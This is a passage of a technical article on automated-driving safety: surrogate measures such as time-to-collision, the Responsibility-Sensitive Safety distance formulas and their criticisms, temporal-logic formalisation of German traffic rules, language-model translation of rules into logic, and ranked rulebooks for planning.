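| Seconds after the leader brakes | Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | TTC (s) | Actual time left before impact (s) |
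|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 | infinite | 2.2 |
| 0.4 | 9.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Until the follower brakes, TTC overstates the time left before a crash, because the formula treats the closing speed as constant while the leader is still slowing. A 4-second threshold marks the scene as unsafe after 0.4 seconds, but a 1.5-second threshold takes nearly 0.9 seconds. By then, a driver who needs a second to react can no longer prevent the crash. TTC also assigns no risk to following so closely, which was the dangerous decision.

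TTC can also be low when there is little danger. A driver about to overtake may come within 6 metres of a slower car at a closing speed of 5 m/s, then move into the next lane as planned. The TTC just before the lane change is 1.2 seconds, the same as in the crash.

Some researchers instead calculate how hard the follower would have to brake. *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (Del Re, Sabry and Olaverri-Monreal, 2026) uses $(v_F-v_L)^2/d$ with a threshold of 3.3 m/s². One second into the scene, this gives 5.1 m/s², which is unsafe. The formula gives twice the deceleration needed to just avoid hitting a leader moving at constant speed. That deceleration is $(v_F-v_L)^2/2d$, or 2.6 m/s², which would make the same instant safe. Braking at either rate would not prevent a collision, because the leader is still braking. Avoiding contact would take about 8.6 m/s², which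 is more than the brakes could deliver in the earlier example of a car heading for a wall.

The harsh-braking label has a different weakness. The follower first receives it for braking at 6 m/s², its only sensible action in the scene. A driver who hit the leader without braking would not receive it. A network trained to avoid harsh braking could therefore learn to brake too gently when a child runs into the road.

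### Do near-crashes predict crashes?

Reasonable evidence links these measures to crashes in general. Kalantari and colleagues cite studies in which conflict counts correlate well with crashes. Drivers who often brake sharply are more likely to crash, and areas with more sharp braking and acceleration have more collisions. They also cite research showing that a follower's crash risk stays low as long as the headway is at least the follower's reaction time.

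Most of these results compare drivers or places, whereas a training label applies to a single stretch of driving. An insurer can use the number of harsh stops to identify risky customers even if most of those stops were justified, because the errors average out over thousands of miles. The errors don't average out in the same way for a network that learns which manoeuvres to avoid. If most harsh stops in the data are correct responses to someone else's mistake, most of the "unsafe" labels on them will be wrong.

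Companies have cited low counts of disengagements, the occasions when a human supervisor takes over from an automated vehicle, as proof of safety. They reason that "almost an accident" happens more often than an accident and so is easier to count. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also object to this, because they expect near-accidents to stop predicting accidents in difficult, rare cases. They give no data, but the argument is plausible. The common near-crash is a late reaction to a braking car, and a system that improves at braking in time may not improve at handling an overturned lorry.

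The measures would not detect the school-bus incidents. If no child is in the road and no other vehicle is on a collision course, TTC is infinite, there is no PET to calculate, and the vehicle has no need to brake harshly.

### Thresholds that move

A fixed threshold treats ten metres in a car park too much like ten metres on a motorway, even if the measure accounts for speed. The studies that Kalantari and colleagues review found more harsh braking in towns than on rural roads or motorways. Moving the threshold changed both the number of events and which drivers appeared safer. Normal headways vary with speed, visibility and type of road, and the researchers conclude that no single safe headway applies everywhere.

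They therefore built a system with adaptive thresholds. It uses recordings of Belgian drivers from the European project, 39 of whom completed every phase and together made 7,163 trips. The system measures speed-weighted headway and harsh events over a rolling window, labels each window as risky or normal, and trains three kinds of model to predict the labels. Labels based on headway were more stable and more sensitive to context than those based on harsh events. A neural network detected more risky windows when the threshold was low, but its results varied more from run to run than those of a simpler method based on decision trees.

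The system adjusts its threshold when a model's success at predicting the labels falls below its previous best. This keeps the labels learnable, but the calculation doesn't use crashes, so the threshold could settle where risk is easy to predict instead of where it is high. The framework can also set the headway threshold at a fixed percentile of the training data. If that were the closest tenth of all following, a tenth would count as risky whether the drivers were excellent or habitual tailgaters.

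### When people feel unsafe

Del Re and colleagues compared fixed thresholds with the moments when people chose to brake. Nine participants sat in a simulator on a moving platform while software drove their car at 80 km/h behind another, aiming for a gap of 5 or 10 metres. The car ahead then slowed at 3, 4.5 or 6 m/s², and the participants could brake whenever they felt unsafe. In some trials the cars would collide if the participant did nothing.

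The participants' braking often did not match the thresholds. For the participant whose results the paper shows in detail, braking and thresholds differed in four of the six scenarios. Part of the reason is that even a 10-metre gap at 80 km/h is a headway of only 0.45 seconds, so the experiment's one-second threshold would class the situation as unsafe before the lead vehicle braked.

The researchers suggest that people react both to sudden danger and to milder danger that lasts. They modelled this with artificial neurons that add up risk over time while gradually forgetting it:

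$$U_t=\beta U_{t-1}+I_t$$

$I_t$ is the current risk reading, $U_t$ is the accumulated total, and $\beta$ is the share of the old total kept at each step. The neuron fires when $U_t$ reaches a threshold, then resets. With $\beta=0.9$ and a threshold of 1, a single reading of 1 makes the neuron fire immediately, while a steady reading of 0.2 takes seven steps. If the same threshold were applied to each reading separately, the steady reading would never reach it.

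Networks of these neurons generally matched the timing of braking, including some responses that the fixed thresholds did not explain, but they also produced false alarms and missed some braking. The researchers fitted a separate network to each participant and did not test it on new people, so the experiment shows that such a model can describe a driver's reactions, but not whether it can predict them.

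A developer could use the moment of braking as a label for perceived danger. Passengers may well want a car that drives in a way that feels safe, and the researchers worry that frightened drivers will take over from automated systems unnecessarily. But people can overestimate or underestimate danger. A person may fear a gap that a computer with faster reactions can handle, while someone who has tailgated for years without a crash may feel comfortable half a second behind the car in front.

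## Safe distance as a formula: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formulas for how much room a vehicle needs in case the car in front brakes hard, and for what it must do once it has less. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, proposed it in the same 2017 paper that calculated how many miles a crash record must cover. They present it as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when they could harm others. RSS replaces a court's case-by-case judgement with a few fixed numbers, so a computer can check any moment of a drive if it knows the positions and speeds.

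### The gap behind another car

The formula comes from one bad scenario. The leader suddenly brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The follower takes some time to respond and, in the worst case, is accelerating during that time. It then brakes, perhaps more gently than the leader, until it stops. The smallest gap that prevents a collision is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

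where

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- $\rho$ is the follower's response time;
- $a$ is the most the follower may accelerate during that time;
- $b_{\min}$ is the least deceleration the follower will achieve once it brakes;
- $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking the follower has to expect from the leader;
- $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ means that a negative result counts as zero.

The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the leader's braking distance, because the leader also moves forward while it stops.

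In the two-car scene, both cars travel at 20 m/s. Suppose the follower accelerates at 2 m/s² during a 1-second response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The follower covers 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s before it brakes, then needs another 60.5 metres to stop. The leader stops in 25 metres. The required gap is therefore 56.5 metres, but the actual gap is only 10 metres. RSS classes the scene as dangerous even though the time-to-collision is infinite.

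If the follower can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s², the required gap falls to 36.3 metres. A car 45 metres behind is therefore safe under this assumption but dangerous under the earlier one. Published values differ at least as much. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the model's logic, gives an example with a response time of only 0.3 seconds. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) picks values that roughly reproduce a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h.

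| Assumptions | $\rho$ (s) | $a$ (m/s²) | $b_{\min}$ (m/s²) | $b_{\max}$ (m/s²) | Required gap at 20 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle braking by the follower | 1.0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 56.5 |
| Firmer braking by the follower | 1.0 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 36.3 |
| Example in Hasuo | 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 34.1 |
| German rule of thumb | 0.6 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 32.0 |

Ten metres is too little in every row. But it would be just enough if a company assumed a half-second response, no acceleration and brakes as good as the lead car's, because the formula then reduces to speed times response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, since the values determine what a driver may assume about everyone else.

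### Sideways distance and the proper response

RSS has a second formula for cars that drift towards each other. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the sideways speeds of the left and right cars, counted as positive towards the right. In the worst case, both cars accelerate towards each other at $a^{\text{lat}}$ during the response time, which changes their sideways speeds to $u_1'=u_1+\rho a^{\text{lat}}$ and $u_2'=u_2-\rho a^{\text{lat}}$. They then reduce their sideways movement at $b^{\text{lat}}$ until it stops. The required distance is

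$$d^{\text{lat}}_{\min}=\mu+\left[\frac{u_1+u_1'}{2}\rho+\frac{u_1'^2}{2b^{\text{lat}}}-\left(\frac{u_2+u_2'}{2}\rho-\frac{u_2'^2}{2b^{\text{lat}}}\right)\right]_+$$

The margin $\mu$ allows for the small wobbles of normal driving. With a response time of 0.6 seconds and a rate of 1.5 m/s² for both sideways acceleration and sideways braking, two cars driving straight could each drift 0.54 metres towards the other, so they need 1.08 metres between them plus the margin.

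A situation is dangerous only if the lengthwise and sideways distances are both too short. Cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are too close lengthwise, but they are safe if they stay far enough apart sideways. The distance that became unsafe last determines the proper response, which is what each car must do to restore safety. If it was the lengthwise distance, the rear car may take up to the response time to react, and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the distance is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than $b_{\max}$. If it was the sideways distance, the cars must stop moving sideways towards each other.

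This makes responsibility for the same ten-metre gap depend on how the gap arose. If the follower gradually closed the gap, it should have started braking within a second of the distance falling below 56.5 metres, and it is responsible if they crash. If the leader cut in ten metres ahead, the lengthwise gap was already too short when the sideways gap also became too short, so the leader should have stopped moving across and is responsible. The follower must still brake or swerve if it can avoid the crash without causing another. The model driver in UN Regulation 157 does not include this distinction.

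### What the proof covers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there would be no collisions if everyone always made the proper response. For one car behind another, they first show that a single emergency stop ends without contact. Since the follower brakes less hard than the leader, the leader will be the slower car after their speeds match. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, and a starting gap larger than $d_{\min}$ leaves room at both times.

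The second part extends this to a whole drive, which begins in a safe state. Each time the situation becomes dangerous, the proper response either restores a safe gap or brings the follower to a halt, and a halted car may not set off again until the gap is safe. Collisions can't happen either during these dangerous periods or outside them.

In heavy traffic, the car does the calculation separately for every other vehicle and follows the strictest limit. This works because no rule requires a car to speed up for a vehicle approaching from behind. If one did, a car between a braking vehicle ahead and a fast one behind might have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

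The theorem assumes that the cars measure positions and speeds correctly and that nobody exceeds the limits in the formula. A single car that follows RSS among human drivers gets a weaker guarantee. It won't run into the back of a leader that brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$ and doesn't reverse, but others can still hit it. A driver in the middle lane of a full motorway can't escape if the cars on both sides steer inwards. Under RSS, a car is therefore responsible for a crash only if it failed to make the proper response.

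In some crashes, RSS doesn't clearly assign responsibility to anyone. Suppose the leader swerves at the last moment around a stationary car and the follower, with no room to swerve, hits it. RSS allowed the follower to assume that the leader was keeping a safe distance, and the leader wasn't involved in the collision. To rule out such crashes, a follower at 30 m/s would need to stay about 45 metres behind the leader, even with excellent brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this requirement because motorway drivers commonly leave much less.

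### Slopes, ice and better brakes

The clearest technical criticism comes from *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), a study funded by Intel, Mobileye's parent company. It confirms the following-distance formula for common situations, but points out that the values it needs are rarely available to a vehicle. If gravity on a 10 per cent downhill slope takes 1 m/s² off the braking of both cars in the two-car scene, the required gap grows from 56.5 to about 73 metres. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car, which leaves less for braking. The follower's brakes may be hot, wet or worn, and the leader's owner may have fitted better ones.

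The two cars also don't drive over exactly the same surface. In snow, the leader may brake on a cleared wheel track while the follower, slightly to one side, brakes on ice. A boulder that falls onto the road can stop the leader faster than braking could.

There is also always some chance that a run of bad sensor readings will hide a danger. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, replies for Intel that a vehicle can have two complete sensing systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If each makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, both will do so together only once in 100 million hours. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but heavy rain could degrade both systems in the same hour, so joint errors may be much more frequent.

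Koopman and colleagues also found a case in which the formula gives too short a gap. The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision before then. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, and the follower can brake at 8 m/s² but the leader, perhaps a loaded lorry, at only 4 m/s². With the same response time and acceleration as before, the formula requires a gap of 1.25 metres. The follower actually needs 7.5 metres, because it gains 3 metres on the leader before it brakes and another 4.5 before it has slowed to the leader's speed. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the follower brakes less hard than the leader. An automated car with good brakes may well violate that assumption, and the researchers add a correction for it.

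A vehicle that always assumed the worst conditions would have to keep gaps too long to be practical. For two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), Koopman and colleagues calculate a required gap of 40.5 metres if the follower can brake at 0.6 to 1 g and the leader at 0.7 to 1 g. If the follower is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 to 0.1 g, the gap is 695 metres. They propose dividing driving into many narrow sets of conditions, such as a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and proving safety for the worst case within each. The vehicle would switch between these sets based on evidence about current conditions. For example, when the temperature was near freezing, it would start assuming ice before it reached a bridge.

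This is a sensible way to keep the formula usable, but the guarantee depends on the vehicle choosing the right set of conditions. If it classifies an icy road as dry, it will calculate a gap hundreds of metres too short.

### Caution and traffic flow

The trade-off between safety and usefulness is clearest in the parameter $b_{\max}$. If a follower had to expect unlimited braking, it would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, and the gap in the two-car scene would rise from 56.5 to 81.5 metres. Weast notes that to guarantee never hitting any car, vehicles would have to keep the distance needed behind a racing car.

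Longer gaps reduce the number of vehicles a road can carry. If cars are 4.5 metres long, a lane moving at 20 m/s carries about 1,180 vehicles an hour with gaps of 56.5 metres and 1,760 with gaps of 36.3 metres. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) reports that today's automated vehicles keep longer headways than human drivers in slow, congested traffic. According to the same study, even longer headways would lower capacity further and might not stop small changes of speed from growing as they pass back along a queue.

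Mobileye responds in *Vision Zero* (2019) that suitable parameters allow assertive driving and still rule out recklessness. The paper also adds a variant for driver assistance, in which the car intervenes mildly while a person drives. Weast argues that the parameter values should also reflect local custom, because what counts as a safe distance may differ between Germany and Italy.

Tuning the parameters makes RSS practical but weakens the claim that the formula defines safety. A regulator who adjusts them until automated cars fit in with local traffic may simply be approving a local habit of tailgating. The proof holds for any values that road users respect, so it doesn't show which values are right.

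### How much of driving the rules cover

Keeping a distance is a small part of driving, and critics object that RSS simplifies the world so much that its guarantees barely apply to real roads, where pedestrians don't behave according to equations. The original paper does extend the model to junctions, car parks, hidden road users and pedestrians. It assumes that a pedestrian standing in a residential street might set off in any direction. With a half-second delay and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², that person could cover 50 centimetres before stopping, so a car must be able to stay out of a circle of that radius around them.

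RSS requires much less caution around a pedestrian waiting at a red light. The car has priority and may assume that the person will stay on the pavement, so it can pass at normal speed. If the person steps out when it is too late to stop, the car isn't responsible. A careful and competent driver who saw a small child at the kerb would probably slow down. RSS would account for this only if it used different assumptions for children and the vehicle recognised the pedestrian as a child.

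Hasuo attributes the gaps in coverage to the amount of work involved, since each type of situation needs its own rule and proof, and there are a huge number of situations. Rules don't need to be proved again, so the collection can only grow. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* applies the model to situations that the US road safety regulator has identified as leading up to crashes. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) speeds up the work with an algorithm that finds the conditions under which a given way of driving through a junction is provably safe.

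Other researchers have made the rules more precise. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the original paper gives equations of motion but doesn't state the rules in a formal logic, so nobody can derive what they jointly imply. It rewrites the rules as obligations and permissions. Such extensions can expose contradictions and fill in missing cases, though a vehicle still has to recognise which case it is in. Duties that don't depend on distance, such as stopping for a school bus, need different traffic rules.

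### Labels, inputs and run-time checks

RSS can provide labels for training data. The simplest is the actual gap minus the required gap, which is −46.5 metres for the follower in the two-car scene. Unlike a crash label, it is available at every instant and shows how far the driving is from the limit. *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (2022) counts a lane change as risky if the gap stays below the RSS distance for a long time. The study of the German rule of thumb uses the RSS distance to search drone recordings of motorways for pairs of cars that go from a safe situation to a dangerous one. Researchers searching for failures in simulation have also used RSS to help decide who was responsible.

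These labels have two weaknesses. At 20 m/s, the label of every recording with a gap between 36.3 and 56.5 metres depends on the braking assumption. The labels also don't distinguish being in danger from driving badly. After a cut-in, the follower has a negative score through no fault of its own, and a network trained on the score alone would learn that the follower drove badly. Hasuo mentions more refined scores that also consider whether the vehicle made the proper response.

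A second approach gives the network RSS distances as an input. *SafeCast* (Liao, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses them, along with each vehicle's position, to forecast where the surrounding vehicles will go, which a planner needs to know before choosing a path. It fixes some RSS parameters, such as a response time of 0.8 seconds on motorways, but estimates acceleration and braking limits from the recorded trajectories. On German motorway recordings, its error five seconds ahead was 0.79 metres, compared with 1.01 metres for the best earlier method.

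Liao and colleagues' method does not fully support their description of the forecasts as inherently compliant with safety limits. Training rewards the network for matching what the vehicles did. If a driver in the recordings tailgates, the most accurate forecast is that the tailgating will continue. This is useful in a forecast, but a policy trained with the same objective would not learn to keep a safe distance.

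Estimating the limits from recordings is also risky when the method is used to control a car, because people seldom brake as hard as they can. If the leader could brake at 8 m/s² but never exceeds 4 m/s² in the data, the calculated gap in the two-car scene falls from 56.5 to 31.5 metres. That gap is too short if the leader brakes as hard as it can, which is the emergency the formula is meant for.

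The third use checks the network's driving on the road and leaves its training unchanged. The network drives as long as the RSS condition holds. When the condition is about to fail, a switch hands control to a much simpler program that carries out the proper response. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), the switch returns control to the network only once the condition holds with some margin. Engineers then have to formally verify only the switch and the simple program, and can treat the network as a black box.

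This is the strongest use of RSS for a learned policy, since it doesn't require the network to learn anything about safe distances. But the network drives unchecked where no rule applies. The positions and speeds usually come from other neural networks, whose mistakes can also make the switch act wrongly. A policy that habitually follows too closely would trigger the switch repeatedly, and passengers would notice the braking.

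Most versions of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety treat the response time as constant. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) covers cars that send some of their computing, such as path planning, to a server by radio, which saves energy but lengthens the response time. It adds a "guarded" state between safe and dangerous, in which the gap is too short for the slower remote response but long enough for the car to switch back to its own computer and respond.

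Suppose the car needs 0.3 seconds to respond by itself, 0.6 seconds through the server and 0.05 seconds to switch. At 20 m/s, with the other values from the first row of the table, a gap above 43.5 metres is safe and one below 35.7 metres is dangerous. Between those distances, the car keeps using the server but prepares its own planner to take over. Dehler and colleagues tested the method in simulation and in a real car and report that it was safer than existing ways of sharing the computing. However, the car can use the server less often, particularly in dense traffic, where gaps are short.

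## Traffic rules written in logic

RSS can't express the Texas school-bus rule, because staying stopped until the bus has finished depends on the order of events, not the size of a gap. Temporal logic, a formal language with operators for time, can express this kind of rule. It combines simple statements about a scene, such as "the car is stationary", using "not", "and", "or" and "if". A program can check any trajectory against the resulting formula.

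### Always, eventually and until

Most driving rules need only three time operators:

- $\mathbf{G}\varphi$ ("always") means that $\varphi$ is true at every moment;
- $\mathbf{F}\varphi$ ("eventually") means that $\varphi$ is true at some moment;
- $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ ("until") means that $\psi$ becomes true at some moment and $\varphi$ is true at every moment before it.

A first attempt at the school-bus rule might be

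$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{signals on}\Rightarrow(\text{stationary}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{signals off})\big)$$

This is too strict, because a car 100 metres away when the signals come on can't stop instantly and would break the rule at once. The "if" part has to read "the signals are on and the car has reached the bus". People who read the statute assume the second condition without noticing.

*Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) surveys the main versions of temporal logic. Linear temporal logic (LTL) deals only with the order of events. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, so a rule can require the car to stop within five seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) also handles measured quantities, such as a speed that must stay below a limit. Mehdipour and colleagues warn that specialists use "safety specification" for any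 rule that something must never happen. "Always stay in lane" is a safety specification in this sense, even though changing lanes is often safe.

Formal traffic rules mostly use "always", because drivers must obey them throughout a trip. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* notes that descriptions of dangerous scenarios rely more on "eventually" and "until".

### One rule in full

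Much of this work uses the German road traffic regulation, the StVO. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) describe how to write a traffic rule in logic. They first split the rule into a premise, which states when it applies, and a conclusion, which states what the driver must do. They then add each exception to the premise with a "not" in front of it. Finally, they define every remaining term so that a computer can calculate it.

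The StVO says that a driver must, as a rule, stay far enough behind another vehicle to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated German motorway rules with the help of court decisions and the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, use the STL version of the distance rule. With shorter names for its terms, it is

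$$\mathbf{G}\Big(\text{same lane}\wedge\text{in front}\wedge\neg\,\mathbf{O}_{[0,t_c]}\big(\text{cut-in}\wedge\mathbf{P}(\neg\,\text{cut-in})\big)\Rightarrow\text{safe distance}\Big)$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", and $\neg$ means "not". The operator $\mathbf{P}$ refers to the previous moment, and $\mathbf{O}_{[0,t_c]}$ means "at least once in the last $t_c$ seconds". A cut-in has just begun if it is true now but was false at the previous moment. The formula requires the ego vehicle to be at a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle started cutting in during the last $t_c$ seconds.

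The rule still needs a definition of "safe distance". *SanDRA* (2025), which uses the rule to check driving decisions made by a language model, calculates the distance with the RSS formula but leaves out the rear car's acceleration during its response time. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and can brake equally hard, a one-second response time gives a safe distance of 20 metres.

Suppose the leader in the two-car scene cut in 10 metres ahead and $t_c$ is three seconds. For those three seconds, the premise is false and the follower can't break the rule. If the gap is still only 15 metres afterwards, the follower breaks it. The formula checks only the result, so the follower can satisfy it by easing off at once or by doing nothing for two seconds and then braking sharply. RSS would require the follower to start braking within its response time. The statute doesn't mention cut-ins, but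 the words "as a rule" allow for exceptions, and the people who formalised it had to decide what those exceptions were.

### How badly a trajectory breaks a rule

A yes-or-no verdict gives a training procedure little information. If a rule requires a gap of at least 20 metres, a gap of 19 metres fails in the same way as a gap of one metre. STL therefore also defines a number called robustness, written $\rho$, which is positive if the trajectory meets the formula and negative if it breaks it. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) gives the standard definition. For a simple comparison, robustness is the margin, so the robustness of "the gap is at least 20 metres" is the gap minus 20. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, and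 "eventually" takes the largest.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 30 | 18 | 10 | 25 |
| Gap minus 20 | 10 | −2 | −10 | 5 |

For this trajectory, the rule "the gap always stays at least 20 metres" has robustness

$$\rho=\min_t\,\big(d(t)-20\big)=10-20=-10$$

The weaker rule "the gap is eventually at least 20 metres" has a robustness of +10.

The minimum does not reflect how long a violation lasts. A driver who drops to 10 metres for a second and one who stays there for twenty minutes both score −10. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) shows this problem with a car that leaves its lane to pass an obstacle. Ordinary robustness gave the same score to a plan that returned to the lane and one that never did, because the car strayed equally far in both. The paper therefore adds a term for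 the violation's duration, with a weight chosen by the designer.

Averaging over time would also account for duration, but some averaged versions of robustness average across rules too. Halder and colleagues give an example in which a trajectory badly breaks one rule, at −100, and barely satisfies another, at 0.1. One such measure scores the pair at about −50, which makes the violation look half as large. The standard minimum gives −100, but if one rule is measured in metres and another in metres per second, the lower number isn't necessarily the worse violation, so the rules need a common scale first.

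### Where translation is hard

The StVO forbids obstructing traffic by driving slowly "without good reason". Esterle and colleagues cite earlier work that measures the obstruction by comparing the car's speed with the average speed of surrounding traffic, but this doesn't define "good reason". The StVO also allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed. A court set the minimum difference at 10 km/h for lorries, and Esterle and colleagues used the same figure for cars because they had no other. They found no official value for "dense traffic", so they defined it as eight or more vehicles within 20 metres.

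Such choices can change a rule a great deal. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) applies the StVO distance rule to American recordings, using the three-second gap that US drivers commonly learn. At 20 m/s, that gap is 60 metres, three times the distance calculated above for the same rule. The recorded drivers' gaps were, on average, around 10 per cent shorter than three seconds.

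*Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describes a project in which a vehicle manufacturer, a law firm and a software company formalised 111 StVO rules for motorways. They wrote each rule twice, once to detect certain compliance and once to detect certain violation. For the distance rule, the first version might require a gap of at least 60 metres, and the second might report any gap below 20 metres. A gap of 40 metres would then be classed as neither, which keeps the rule's vagueness visible. For training, this is arguably better than a single threshold, because a developer can leave doubtful cases unlabelled.

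Traffic rules can have many exceptions, and each one adds terms to define. German drivers, for example, must keep right except in dense traffic with several lanes, or in towns on roads with marked lanes. Outside towns, on a road with three lanes in one direction, they may stay in the middle lane if there is a vehicle in the right lane now and then.

Some rules conflict. On German motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let others in one at a time. Esterle and colleagues point out that the StVO doesn't make the merging rule an exception to the right-of-way rule, and that courts often split the blame when such a merge ends in a crash. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes running formalised rules side by side so that software can find conflicts like this one.

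Other terms depend on predictions. The Vienna Convention defines giving way as not moving on if that might force others to brake or swerve abruptly, so a program checking this rule has to estimate how others would have had to react. Esterle and colleagues left the right of way for later work. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, has since covered junctions with traffic lights, with signs, and with neither.

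Even "the signals are on" usually comes from a neural network that interprets camera images. If the network is wrong, the formula gives a wrong result with no sign of an error. The remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin, used as input, would make the premise of the school-bus rule false. A rule with a false premise counts as satisfied, so the Waymo vehicle could drive past the bus and still have a perfect compliance record.

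Rules also vary between countries and even towns, so a developer needs a separate set for each place. In 2020, for example, Esterle and colleagues noted that some US states had only begun to adopt the zip rule. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes an experimental system that looks up the local law and uses a language model to give the planner guidance on it.

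Esterle and colleagues reason that if nearly all drivers in a recording break a formula, the formula is probably a bad translation of the traffic rule. Their own formulas passed this test. Drivers in a German recording were too close to the vehicle in front about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent in a Chinese one. In both, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. The recordings can't show whether those drivers were careless or the required gap was too long.

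### Translation by language models

Experts wrote nearly all of these formulas by hand, which is slow. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model, GPT-4.1, could instead translate traffic rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The test used 20 rules that German courts have derived from one road marking, the solid white line. The model got 15 rules right when it first had to identify who must do what and then describe the scene. It got 12 right when it translated directly, with 19 worked examples in the prompt, and 11 in a version that started from simplified English.

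All three methods failed on the rule against starting to overtake where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, because they lost the connection between the narrow lane and the ban. In another rule, direct translation turned a lane for traffic going "straight ahead or turning left" into one for traffic doing both. The model also tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a permanent ban, partly because Prolog has no built-in operators for time.

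The error rate can be much higher when the target is temporal logic. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a system that translates general requirements, not traffic law, into LTL. Of its formulas, 93.7 per cent were grammatically correct, but only 27.8 per cent had the intended meaning. General-purpose language models from 2024 scored between 7 and 15 per cent on the same test, though current ones may well do better. The gap between grammatical correctness and intended meaning matters more for safety, because software can easily reject a malformed formula but has no simple way to detect a well-formed one with the wrong meaning.

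One remedy is for the system to ask a person when it is unsure. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) applies this to robot instructions, such as going to a monument and taking a picture. It translated 94 to 99 per cent of the instructions correctly, depending on the confidence level the user chose, and asked for help with at most 4 per cent. The person who gives a robot an instruction knows what it means, but an engineer who is asked about a traffic code may not. Zin and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 often translated a vague phrase as a term like "safe distance" with no number. A stronger model can't supply the number from the statute alone, because the statute doesn't contain one.

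### Passing a stopped van

Suppose a van has stopped in the ego vehicle's lane, next to a solid white line, and the oncoming lane is empty. The ego vehicle can obey the marking by waiting behind the van or make progress by crossing the line to pass it, but it can't do both.

Developers often give each rule a weight and add up the weighted violations, but the right weights vary from scene to scene, and enough small violations can outweigh a serious one. A rulebook instead ranks the rules, and the car breaks a lower-ranked rule only to satisfy a higher-ranked one. In the strictest form, called lexicographic, the planner compares two trajectories on the most important rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

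Halder and colleagues work through a similar case, in which a car has to leave its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle. They rank avoiding collisions above making progress, and progress above staying in lane. These are the costs for four of their trajectories, where 0 means no violation:

| Trajectory | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 |
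| Pass and stay out | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Stop behind the vehicle | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Stay in lane and hit it | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The first three options tie on collisions and the fourth does worse, so the fourth is ruled out. Stopping is ruled out next because it makes less progress, and the choice between the remaining two depends on returning to the lane.

Violations are scored in whole numbers because, with exact measurements, a difference of 0.001 on the top rule would override any difference on the rest. Halder and colleagues therefore sort violations into a few levels, which also lets them combine the ranking into a single score. In this example, leaving the lane has levels up to 3 and lack of progress up to 6. If each level counts 1 for leaving the lane and 4 for lack of progress, and a collision counts 32, no combination of lower-ranked violations can outweigh a higher one. The four trajectories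 then score 5, 6, 20 and 48, and an ordinary planner can minimise this score.

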